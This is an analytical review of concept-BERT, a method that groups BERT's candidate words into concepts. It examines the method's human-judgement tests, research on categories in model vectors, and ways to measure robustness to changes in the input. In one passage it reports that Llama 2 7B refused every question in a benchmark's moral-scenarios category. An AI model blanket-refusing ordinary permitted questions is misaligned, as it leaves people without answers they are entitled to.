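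## Testing agreement with human judgement

To test whether concept-BERT's ranking agrees with human judgement, Shani and colleagues asked people whether its completions made sense. They took their sentences from *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020), which turned the American game show *Family Feud* into test questions for language models. Contestants on the show try to guess the most common answers that 100 people gave to an everyday question, so most questions have several good answers.

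BERT fills in missing words rather than answering questions, so Shani and colleagues rewrote the questions by hand as first-person statements. For example, "Name something you are likely making if you buy milk, eggs, sugar and cream" became "I bought milk, eggs, sugar and cream to make a ____." The test used 100 of these sentences.

### Ratings of single words

For each test sentence, the researchers collected all the words in concept-BERT's ten highest-ranked groups, along with BERT's ten most probable words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the sentence with one of these words at a time. Three workers rated each word as likely (a score of 1), possible but unlikely (0.5) or making no sense (0). The instructions used the parent-teacher sentence as an example, with "parent" rated as likely, "grandfather" as possible but unlikely, and "schedule"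 as making no sense.

A word's score is the mean of its three ratings, and a group's score is the mean of its words' scores. Concept-BERT's top group scored 95% on average, compared with 84% for BERT's top word. Concept-BERT also scored higher at every other depth, down to the tenth place.

The paper gives no margin of error for this difference, but if the two systems' scores were independent, the standard error over 100 sentences would be at most about 4.3 points. This upper limit assumes that every score is either 0 or 1, which is when scores in that range vary most. The standard error would be smaller if both systems did well on the same sentences, which is likely. The 11-point difference is therefore probably not due to chance.

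The cause is harder to identify. Averaging doesn't by itself raise scores, so comparing a group's average with a single word's score doesn't necessarily favour Concept-BERT. Concept-BERT may even have had the harder task, because ten groups usually contain more than ten words, including some to which BERT assigns lower probabilities.

A more serious limitation is that the workers rated words, not concepts. Nobody asked them whether "mom", "mother" and "dad" express the same idea. If a program grouped "mother", "principal" and "son", and the workers found each word likely, the group would score 100%, the same as a group of "mom" and "mother". The 95% therefore shows that the words in the top groups make sense, but not that they belong together.

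The only evidence on whether the words in a group belong together is that word2vec similarity was higher within groups than between them. This measure doesn't involve human judgement or take the sentence into account, and it can give a high score to a group that contains both "mom" and "dad". The paper doesn't explain how it treats groups of one word, which would raise the average similarity within groups if each word counted as perfectly similar to itself.

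A system also gets full marks on the rating scale for any list of likely words, even if the list leaves out the answer most people would give. Shani and colleagues didn't test the paraphrase counts without the grouping, so the 11 points could come from either.

### Words on which the two rankings disagree

Shani and colleagues also looked at 282 words that one system ranked above the middle 15% of its ranking and the other ranked below the middle 15% of its own. Eight computer science graduate students volunteered to rate these words, along with 303 that both systems ranked in the middle. Two students rated each word on the same scale as before.

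| Position in the rankings | Mean rating | Mean difference from the sentence's middle words |
|---|---|---|
| High in concept-BERT, low in BERT | .84 | +.304 |
| Middle in both | .74 | – |
| High in BERT, low in concept-BERT | .66 | −.142 |

When the systems disagreed, people tended to prefer concept-BERT's choices. BERT's choices weren't generally bad, though, since .66 is between "possible but unlikely" and "likely".

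The last column adjusts for some sentences having more good completions than others. This widens the gap between the two kinds of disputed word from .18 to about .45. If these figures are averages over words, concept-BERT's choices came mostly from sentences with poor middle words (averaging about .54), while BERT's came from sentences with better ones (about .80). The paper doesn't discuss this, or report how many of the 282 words were of each kind.

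Some words move a long way in the paper's examples. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of a ranking to 1 at the top, "cycling" rose from .06 to .77 in "When I retired I started ____." In a sentence about what to use against the sun at the beach, "soap" fell from .74 to .03. People would probably approve of both changes. However, all eight examples favour concept-BERT, so they don't show how often it makes a ranking worse.

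Grouping could explain why "cycling" rose in the ranking. Each word takes the rank of its group, so "cycling" would move up if it were grouped with a more probable word, perhaps "travelling".

The fall of "soap" is harder to attribute to grouping. About 74 of BERT's 100 completions were less probable than "soap", and a group's best probability can't be lower than any member's. For grouping alone to put "soap" near the bottom, almost all of those 74 words would have to join groups containing a word more probable than "soap". More likely, "soap" appeared on few of the paraphrases' lists, or the paraphrase filter removed many of the words below it. Either way, the improvement would come from running BERT on several wordings, which doesn't require concepts.

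### Why BERT's ranking appears to run backwards

For the disputed and middle words together, Shani and colleagues calculated the average rating of all the words down to each rank. This average fell as they moved down concept-BERT's ranking, as it should with a good ranking, but rose as they moved down BERT's. The correlations had strengths of .91 and .54 respectively. The researchers take this contrast as further support for their method.

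But this contrast comes partly from how they selected the words. Every disputed word near the top of one ranking is near the bottom of the other, so if concept-BERT is right about most of them, BERT has to be wrong about those words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT ranks 50 words high, of which 40 are good, and 50 words low, of which 10 are good. Concept-BERT moves five of the bad words from high to low and five of the good words from low to high. On these ten words alone, BERT's ranking looks completely backwards, because it puts every bad word above every good one. But over all 100 words, BERT puts 80 in the correct half and concept-BERT puts 90.

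The upward trend for BERT therefore adds little to the ratings of .84 and .66. The significance tests are also doubtful. Each point on these curves averages in all the words before it, so neighbouring points are far from independent, and an ordinary test would overstate the evidence. Shani and colleagues also varied the threshold for a dispute and took the result as a sign of robustness, but they did not change the input in this test.

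### Whether the models know everyday categories

Grouping can only work well if the model's outputs or vectors contain something like human concepts. In the same paper, Shani and colleagues tested this with 100 everyday objects. For each object, they took more general categories and more specific types from WordNet, such as "footwear" and "sandal" for "shoe".

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe. Google's BERT and T5 had to complete statements like "A sandal is a type of ____", and passed if the right word was among their 50 most probable completions. The models recognised between 30% and 83% of the more general categories, while people recognised 88%. For the more specific types, the models scored between 43% and 60%, while people scored 96%.

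These figures probably understate BERT's ability, because it can't fill a single gap with a two-word term like "domestic animal", one of WordNet's categories for "dog", and synonyms of the expected word were marked wrong. The GPT models had an advantage because the right answer to every scored question was "yes". However, neither answered "yes" to any of 200 questions about random pairs, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. The human scores came from six members of the research group, who may not be typical.

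The models weren't always consistent either. People who know that sandals are shoes and shoes are footwear can infer that sandals are footwear. In chains like this, when the models accepted the first two statements, BERT accepted the third 79% of the time, T5 47%, GPT-3.5 88% and GPT-4 83%. All four also sometimes accepted a relation in the wrong direction, as if shoes were a type of sandal.

Shani and colleagues also tested inheritance, the principle that what is true of a category should be true of its members. They took facts from Quasimodo, a database of common knowledge. For example, if a model accepted that footwear affects the skeletal system, they checked whether it also accepted this for shoes and for sandals. The last column below covers only cases in which the model accepted the fact for the middle category, such as shoes.

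| Model | Footwear to shoe | Footwear to sandal | Footwear to sandal, if accepted for shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .85 | .80 | .92 |
| T5 | .56 | .68 | .93 |
| GPT-3.5 | .73 | .72 | .85 |
| GPT-4 | .73 | .73 | .85 |

Shani and colleagues take the higher figures in the last column as a sign that the models understand the hierarchy to some extent. But some facts are easy to accept about almost anything. A model that accepts such a fact for footwear and shoes will probably accept it for sandals too, whether or not it has learned how the three are related.

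A perfect score isn't the right target either, because real categories have exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds that can't fly. The scores also aren't a fair way to rank the models, since each model was tested only on facts it had accepted about the general category, which left 709 facts for BERT and 262 for T5. The paper also doesn't explain why its main text reports facts for 37 objects while its appendix gives 52 for T5 and 51 for the GPT models.

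### Categories in the models' vectors

A model's answer to a question depends partly on the wording. Its vectors may contain categories that its answers don't reveal, and concept-BERT forms its groups from vectors. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors of more than 40 models with data from three 1970s psychology studies, in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories (a robin, for example, is a typical bird).

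The researchers clustered each model's vectors into the same number of categories as people used. They measured agreement between the clusters and the human categories on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about .55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a bigger version of the model in concept-BERT, reached .60 and matched or beat some models 100 times its size.

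The models did worse on typicality. The researchers checked whether items that people considered more typical had vectors closer to the vector for their category name. The correlation was .38 for BERT and below .15 for most models that read from left to right. The layers that separated categories best tended to do worse on typicality.

These results suggest that clustering vectors can recover broad categories, which is moderately encouraging for a layer built on BERT. They are less encouraging for choosing one word to represent a group. Concept-BERT's diagrams highlight the word at the centre of each group, but a word's central position doesn't reliably predict whether people would find it typical. The results also come from familiar categories such as furniture and fruit, so they don't show whether a model would group "snow" with "slippery roads" as reasons for missing a holiday.

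Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a closer match to human judgement when models inferred a concept from a description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, produced the intended word 80% of the time after one solved example and 89% after 24. The researchers then compared the vectors it computed from the descriptions with several kinds of human judgement.

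These vectors sorted objects into the categories people had chosen for them, with 91% accuracy, compared with 78% for an older system with one fixed vector per word. They also predicted people's ratings of particular features, such as how fast an animal is. The correlation with those ratings was above .5 for 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

A harder task was odd-one-out, in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the third object changes the comparison. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. LLaMA3-70B's vectors predicted 52% of people's choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and no model could predict more than about 68%, because people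 disagree with each other. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which are probably hard to learn from text alone.

Du et al. (2025) used the same task but had models make the choices. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. From each set of choices, they derived 66 dimensions that predict which objects count as similar. Many of the models' dimensions, such as whether something is related to animals, were easy to interpret, and the models' results agreed strongly with people's.

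*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) disputes that models have a stable set of concepts. It compared different ways of eliciting concepts for the same 30 items, including feature lists and triplet choices. In the human data, a map built from some of the triplet choices predicted 75% of the rest, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

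The methods may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues gave the model a definition and examples, which remove much of a single word's ambiguity, while Concept-BERT's vectors come from a word in one sentence, without a definition or examples. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text. A model can therefore have human-like categories in its vectors and still rank next words in ways that don't reflect them. A concept layer could help in that case, but evidence about the vectors can't show that it does.

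### Comparing concepts with many people's answers

A better test of agreement would be to ask many people to complete the same sentence, group their answers by meaning, and compare each group's share of the answers with the concept layer's score. Unlike ratings of single words, this would show whether the layer ranks the most common ideas first and whether its probabilities match how often people give them.

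ProtoQA already contains much of the necessary data. Boratko and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of its 154 newly written questions, and two experts grouped the answers independently before agreeing on a final version. The experts' independent groupings were similar, with an average agreement score of 83 out of 100. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 people mentioned washing and 30 mentioned breakfast. Shani and colleagues used ProtoQA's questions but didn't compare concept-BERT's ranking with the counts of people's answers. The counts would still be useful, although they wouldn't transfer perfectly to the rewritten sentences and BERT couldn't produce answers of several words.

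The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c / q_c)$, is one way to compare the share of people who express each concept, $p_c$, with the model's probability for that concept, $q_c$. It is 0 if the two match exactly for every concept.

Suppose 60% of people say that bad weather keeps them from getting home for the holidays, 30% say work and 10% say money. One model gives these concepts probabilities of .5, .4 and .1, and another gives .1, .3 and .6. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.02 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Raters might call all three reasons likely, and both models would then get full marks in a test like the one for concept-BERT.

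Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, applied this measure to 101 new questions about details that a sentence leaves out, such as where someone would put cheese on a pizza. They collected 100 answers to each question from people in the United States and sorted these and the models' answers into the same concepts. On the 46 test questions, answers from another 30 people had a divergence of 0.06 from the original distribution. Without a solved example, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had divergences of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.82.

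These models therefore differed from people much more than people differed from each other, even after grouping. Some of the gap could come from errors in the automatic sorting, and newer models may do better. But the gap suggests that combining different wordings isn't enough to make a model's answers match people's.

Cheng and colleagues checked their automatic measure against versions in which experts grouped and matched the answers. On development questions from their own data, the correlation was about .73, compared with about .25 for ProtoQA's original scoring method. However, when a model had the right concepts in the right order and only the proportions were wrong, the new measure's correlation with the expert version was only around .2. Small differences between two ways of scoring concepts would therefore be difficult to detect with this measure.

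The rule for matching answers to concepts can also affect the result. One of the systems that Boratko and colleagues tested got 3.4% of the available points for its first answer when they matched answers using WordNet. The same answers got 49.1% with a looser rule based on vectors from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. People's scores rose only from 78.4% to 81.2%. A loose rule can make a model seem to agree with people by accepting answers that only resemble theirs.

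Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, made a similar comparison on ProtoQA. Jo drew 100 answers per question from a small Llama model, grouped them by meaning and calculated each group's probability. The distance between this distribution and that of people's answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged about .74 before further training and .67 on unseen questions afterwards. Before further training, none of the model's answers matched a human answer on about 30% of the questions, so grouping can't help with those.

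Models can also concentrate too heavily on one answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' combined answers were more concentrated than people's. The models also rarely gave some of people's common second choices, such as "orange" and "tomato". Parikh counted words without grouping synonyms, but grouping would make little difference to an answer like "oak", and it could never lower the leading answer's share.

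None of these studies compares grouped and ungrouped predictions from the same frozen model. If researchers sorted BERT's words into people's concepts and added up their probabilities, the ungrouped version would already be grouped by concept. For a fair comparison, they could instead score each human concept by its single most probable word. In the parent-teacher example, the mother concept would then get .20 instead of .38, before rescaling the scores to add up to 1.

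The people who define the reference concepts should also do so without seeing the layer's groups. Running each version with and without the paraphrases would separate the effect of grouping from that of the paraphrases. If grouping explains concept-BERT's advantage, the grouped scores should be closer to people's answers even when BERT's input is only the original sentence.

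## What robustness means here and how to measure it

Shani and colleagues base their claim of robustness on the disputed words, which one system ranked high and the other low. When they tightened the threshold so that only stronger disagreements counted, BERT's accuracy on these words fell by more than 10%, while concept-BERT's fell by less than 2%. They take this as a hint that their method increases robustness.

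The threshold in their graph runs from about 34% to 42%. They don't define it, but it is probably the share of each list that counts as high or low, which was 42.5% in their main comparison because they left out the middle 15%. Accuracy is presumably the mean rating of the words that a system ranked high. If so, BERT's figure fell because the words it ranked high made less sense when concept-BERT ranked them near the bottom rather than just below the middle.

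This is useful evidence about agreement with human judgement. It suggests that concept-BERT's strong disagreements with BERT deserve more trust than its mild ones, and that its advantage doesn't depend on a particular threshold. But the researchers changed only their rule for selecting words. The input and each system's rankings stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether a typo or a paraphrase would change the concepts. Stricter thresholds also leave fewer words, and the paper gives no margins of error for the two curves.

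Concept-BERT may resist changes in wording because of its paraphrase filter: a word that BERT proposes for only one phrasing should have little effect. If two people phrase the same thought differently, their paraphrases may overlap, and so may the words that pass the filter. However, the groups still depend on vectors from the one sentence the user typed. Shani and colleagues could have tested this by feeding in one of their existing paraphrases as the original sentence and comparing the concepts, but they report no such test.

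### Why fixed groups reduce the measured change

Some stability follows from arithmetic alone. Let $p(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ before a change to the input and $q(v)$ its probability afterwards. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$d_{\text{words}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

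Now sort the words into concepts, use the same concepts before and after the change, and score each concept by adding up its words. The distance between the concept distributions can't be larger than the distance between the word distributions. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) states for this measure. The proof takes one line:

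$$d_{\text{concepts}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_C \Big|\sum_{v \in C} \big(p(v) - q(v)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_C \sum_{v \in C} |p(v) - q(v)| = d_{\text{words}}$$

The middle step holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The last step holds because each word belongs to exactly one concept, so summing over all the concepts counts every word once.

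The guarantee still applies when a word belongs to several concepts, as it can in Conceptizer's fixed vocabulary. Splitting a word's probability equally among nine concepts has the same effect as assigning the word to one of the nine at random, and *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* (2026) proves the inequality for rules that involve chance too.

Take the earlier probabilities for the parent-teacher sentence, and suppose a small change to the sentence shifts them as follows (all the numbers are invented):

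| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teacher" | .22 | .20 | −.02 |
| "mom" | .20 | .14 | −.06 |
| "mother" | .18 | .26 | +.08 |
| mother concept ("mom" and "mother") | .38 | .40 | +.02 |

The other words keep their probabilities. The most probable word changes from "teacher" to "mother", but the mother concept ranks first both times. The distance is .08 for the words and .02 for the concepts.

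Grouping shrinks the distance because the fall in the probability of "mom" cancels most of the rise in the probability of "mother". If both probabilities had risen or fallen together, grouping the words would not have reduced the distance, so only an experiment can show how large the benefit is for real changes to the input.

The inequality also holds for groups that make no sense. In this example, grouping "teacher" with "mother" gives a distance of .06. If every word's probability rises or falls at random by the same small amount, and we pair the words at random, the two changes in a pair cancel half the time, so pairing halves the distance on average. Random groups of four reduce it by more than 60%. A smaller distance between concepts than between words is therefore not evidence that the concepts capture meaning.

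### How a top concept can become less stable

The top concept can change when the top word doesn't, as the earlier example of ideas A and B showed. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, even when the distance is small. Suppose "son" has a probability of .30, while "mom" and "mother" have .14 each. After a change to the sentence, "son" has .29 and the other two have .15 each. "Son" is still the most probable word by a wide margin, but the mother concept rises from .28 to .30 and now ranks first. If the extra .01 comes from words outside these groups, the distance is .02 for both words and concepts.

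If each concept were scored by its most probable word, "son" would stay first here, because with fixed groups the leading concept can change only if the most probable word overall changes. But in the table above, this scoring would make the leading concept switch from "teacher" to the mother concept, as BERT's top word does.

The guarantee no longer holds if the layer forms new groups for every input, because the proof assumes the same groups before and after the change. Suppose a typo leaves the probabilities of "teacher", "mom" and "mother" at .22, .20 and .18, but shifts their vectors enough that "mother" moves from the concept containing "mom" to the one containing "teacher". The distance between the word distributions is 0. But the probability of the "mom" concept falls from .38 to .20, and that of the "teacher" concept rises from .22 to .40, so the distance between the concept distributions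 is .18.

Conceptizer's formula has this guarantee because its groups and weights are fixed. Concept-BERT does not, because it regroups the words for each sentence. A version of Conceptizer that chose one concept for each word based on the sentence would also lose the guarantee.

BERT's vectors respond strongly to wording. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave BERT and similar models statements of fact with a gap, such as "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____". BERT-large's vectors at the gap clustered mainly by the statement's phrasing rather than by its subject. This may matter less for concept-BERT, which compares different words within one sentence. If a new phrasing shifted all their vectors equally, the groups would stay much the same, but it may not.

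### Flip rate and answer entropy

Many studies of robustness record only the top answer and count how often it changes. For $N$ sentences with $K$ altered versions each, the flip rate is:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(a_i^{(k)} \neq a_i^{(0)}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{(0)}$ is the answer to the original sentence and $a_i^{(k)}$ is the answer to its altered version $k$. For example, if 30 of 400 altered versions change the answer, the flip rate is 7.5%.

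Papers define flip rates in different ways. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests medical models that read images, counts a question as a flip if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. This rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the rate would be 10% with one paraphrase and 41% with five. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. A fair comparison must use the same definition and the same number of altered versions for every system.

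Measuring robustness to small and large changes separately also helps, since a concept layer might withstand a single typo but not a complete rewording. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each perturbation strength.

Answer entropy is the entropy of the answers to the altered versions of one question. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, define it as:

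$$H(A) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(A_j)\log_2 P(A_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of different answers and $P(A_j)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_j$. For most kinds of perturbation, they altered each multiple-choice question four times. For each alteration, they shuffled the options five times and kept the most common answer, so that their order would not affect the result.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the model gives the same new answer to all four altered versions, the answer entropy is 0 but the flip rate is 100%. This happens because entropy compares the answers to the altered versions with each other, while the flip rate compares each of them with the answer to the original.

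Both measures should also exclude changes unrelated to the input. Wordtune may return different paraphrases for the same sentence on different days, which could change concept-BERT's answer. Running each unaltered sentence several times would show how often this happens. With a model that generates text, researchers can avoid random variation by always taking the most probable token.

### A fair way to count changes

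Grouping can lower these measures without making the model any steadier. Suppose BERT's top words for four altered versions of a sentence are "mom", "mother", "mother" and "teacher". Their entropy is 1.5 bits. Replacing each word with its concept makes three of the four answers the same, so the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) gives the general rule that applying a fixed function to a random quantity can't raise its entropy. The flip rate can't rise either, because two identical words always have the same concept.

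If researchers counted word changes for BERT and concept changes for the layer, the layer would have an advantage. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with maths answers in *Same Question, Different Answers*. The stronger models looked fairly stable when the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", but less stable when each wrong number had its own label.

The solution is to sort both systems' answers into the same human-defined concepts, such as the expert groupings in ProtoQA, before counting flips. The most probable word in a layer's top group could stand for the whole group. A change from "mom" to "mother" then wouldn't count as a flip for either system, but a change from "teacher" to "mother" would. In the table above, BERT's answer would still flip, but the answer from a layer that adds probabilities would not. That improvement would be a real effect of adding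 the probabilities.

A fixed set of human concepts also provides a consistent rule for deciding whether a layer has changed its answer. This is hard to decide when the layer forms new groups for each input. For example, the top group might be "mom", "mother" and "dad" for one version of the input, and "mom" and "parents" for another.

### Reporting accuracy as well

The useless layer described earlier, which puts everything into one concept, would have a flip rate and an answer entropy of 0. Elazar and colleagues tested a similarly extreme baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact. It gave the same answer for every pair of phrasings but was only 23.1% accurate. The base version of BERT gave the same answer for 58.5% of pairs and was 45.8% accurate.

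Training a model to be more consistent can make it less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT further to make its predictions agree across phrasings, then tested it on types of fact held out from that training. Without the part of the training that rewarded correct words, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. With that part included, consistency rose only to 64.0%, but accuracy rose to 47.4%.

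Accuracy alone is also misleading, because gains and losses can cancel. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B was 16.9% accurate on TruthfulQA's original questions. Taking the most common verdict across several phrasings of each question gave the same accuracy, but changed the verdict on 23.1% of the questions. Answers were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. *perturber* (2026) reports that swapping easily confused words had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

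Two models can also have the same flip rate but lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of perturbation changed about 19.5% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen but 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, because more of GPT-4.1-Nano's changed answers had been right.

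One way to combine the two requirements is to count an answer as right only if the model gives it for every phrasing. By this measure, BERT's accuracy in the tests by Elazar and colleagues falls from 45.8% to 27.0%. ProtoQA's questions have several good answers, so a test of concept layers would need a different measure of accuracy, such as the share of people who gave the layer's top-ranked concept.

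### Changes that keep the meaning

A flip is an error only if the altered sentence still calls for the same answer. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. They then checked the meaning with a language model and with two-way entailment. When people compared about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they judged that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions. In the set with the lowest agreement, the other 8% could account for most of a flip rate of 10%. In a small test, it would be safer for people to check every altered sentence.

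Sentences with a gap need an extra check, because a paraphrase can keep the meaning but change which words fit. "I bought milk, eggs, sugar and cream to make a ____" allows "cake" but not "pancakes". If the paraphrase ends with "to make some ____", "pancakes" fits. The people checking the sentences should therefore confirm that the same words fit both versions.

The paraphrases also shouldn't come from Wordtune. Concept-BERT uses Wordtune to reword its input, so the test might give it phrasings it would have generated itself.

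The data from Elazar and colleagues are close to what such a test needs. Experts wrote or corrected 328 phrasings for 38 types of fact, and annotators agreed with 95.5% of the paraphrases they checked. But most of the missing words are names such as "NBC" or "Amsterdam", which have few synonyms, so grouping would have little to combine. The everyday sentences from ProtoQA are a better choice because their answers can be worded in many ways.

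### Separating grouping from paraphrasing

Running five versions on the same altered sentences would show whether any added stability comes from the groups or from the paraphrases:

| Version | Input to BERT | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | one sentence | none |
| Paraphrasing only | the sentence and its paraphrases | none |
| Grouping only | one sentence | by meaning |
| Random groups | one sentence | random, with the same sizes |
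| Paraphrasing and grouping | the sentence and its paraphrases | by meaning |

The versions with paraphrases would average BERT's probabilities over the phrasings, and the versions with groups would add up the probabilities in each group. Wordtune could still supply the paraphrases, because only the test sentences have to come from elsewhere.

Concept-BERT's scoring formula would not work for the version with grouping only. With one sentence, every word has the same count, so the top group would always contain BERT's top word. Once both answers were sorted into people's concepts, this version would always give the same answer as BERT and so have the same flip rate. If concept-BERT's top concept is more stable than BERT's, that must come from the paraphrases or from the way the groups combine with them. The test should include the complete system, with its original formula, as an extra run.

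Paraphrasing a question can change a model's results even when its predictions aren't grouped. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to write paraphrases of a factual question before answering it, and the share of correct answers rose for six of them. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. They didn't test whether paraphrasing also made the answers more stable.

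The random groups would show how much stability comes from merging words regardless of their meaning. Zheng and Shani use a control with randomised synonyms in their training experiments, and the same idea suits a frozen model. The program should draw many sets of random groups and average the results, since a single set could do well or badly by chance. If groups based on meaning are no more stable than random ones at the same accuracy, their meaning isn't what makes them stable.

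A further run could measure how many flips come from forming new groups for every input. The program would apply the original sentence's groups to the altered version and put any new word in its own group. If this gave far fewer flips than regrouping, a fixed vocabulary of groups would probably be a better basis for a robust layer.

Because every version would receive the same sentences, researchers could use McNemar's test, as Elazar and colleagues did, which counts only the cases where two versions differ. Suppose each of 100 sentences has one altered form, and the answer stays the same for 12 sentences only with groups based on meaning and for 5 only with random groups. If the two kinds of group were equally stable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. With 200 sentences and a split of 24 to 10, it would occur about 2% of the time. The 100 sentences that Shani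 and colleagues used to evaluate concept-BERT might therefore be too few to detect a difference of this size.

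## What happens when the input is changed

Two experiments each change a model's input and compare two ways of getting its answer. The results are mostly steadier when researchers read or mark the full reply. Neither experiment groups a model's candidate words and adds up their probabilities, so both are only indirect evidence that a concept layer makes predictions steadier.

### Reading one letter or the whole answer

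In *Look at the Text*, the 2024 study that supplied the definition of answer entropy, Wang and colleagues gave four chat models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and instructed the models to reply with a single letter. The models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all now several generations old.

You can get a model's answer by picking whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the first token of its reply, or by letting it write the reply and then working out which option it chose. The two methods can give different answers because the models didn't always begin with a letter. Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 always began with a space. Taking the letter probabilities from a later token made these models' results only slightly steadier.

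The researchers trained a version of Mistral to identify which option the model chose in each full reply, whether or not the choice was right. They trained it on 2,000 replies that they had labelled by hand, and it was correct more than 99% of the time. For example, one reply gives the least common multiple of 4 and 10 as "(C) 40", so its correct label is C, although the answer to the question is 20. The trained Mistral is a kind of collapsing function, since it assigns many possible replies to a few options.

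The researchers then made four altered versions of each question for each type of change: replacing single letters ("pdinciple" for "principle"), scrambling the letters inside words, or swapping the positions of four words. This table gives the answer entropy for two of these changes and how often the first token and the full reply gave different answers.

| Model | The two readings differ | Changed letters: first token | Changed letters: full reply | Swapped words: first token | Swapped words: full reply |
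|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

If three of the four altered versions get the same answer and one gets a different answer, the entropy is 0.81 bits. The average would be 0.63 if 78% of the questions had one differing answer and the rest had none, and 0.40 if 49% did. The real mixture is more varied, but these figures show that the difference is substantial and that many answers still changed between versions when the researchers read the full reply.

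The full reply was no steadier for Mistral, whose two readings mostly agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of the full reply grows as the two readings differ more often. This conclusion depends mainly on the contrast between Mistral and the other three models. With changed letters, the advantage was 0.20 for both Gemma and Llama 2 13B, although Gemma's readings differed much more often.

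This is probably because the first token's probabilities can favor an answer the model was never going to write. If the model is about to write "Answer:", all four answer letters may have low probabilities as the first token, and a small change to the question could easily reorder them. Reading the full reply avoids this problem but doesn't combine the probabilities of different wordings.

Answers taken from the full reply were more accurate than those taken from the first token, as well as steadier. On the unaltered questions, Gemma scored 50.8% with the full reply and 30.2% with the first token, and Llama 2 7B scored 43.1% and 34.9%. But some of the stability was of little use. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of the 895 questions in a category about moral scenarios. A model that refuses every version of a question has an answer entropy of 0, so refusals may have lowered Llama's average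 entropy.

Changing the order of the options had a larger measured effect than misspelling the question. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 with the first token and 0.68 with the full reply. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, where voting over shuffled options removes some of the variation. The researchers couldn't use this voting when they were testing the effect of order itself.

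They also added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". This changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of the questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and the full reply much less often. For Mistral, the first-token answer and the full reply each changed on about a quarter of the questions. Not all of these changes are errors, because a model that was guessing may be right to switch to "I don't know" once that option is available.

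### Marking answers by meaning

A model can also seem unstable because the marking is too strict. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and 12 prompt templates. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are available only as commercial services. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates word the instructions, label the options and ask for a reply in different ways, but the question stays the same.

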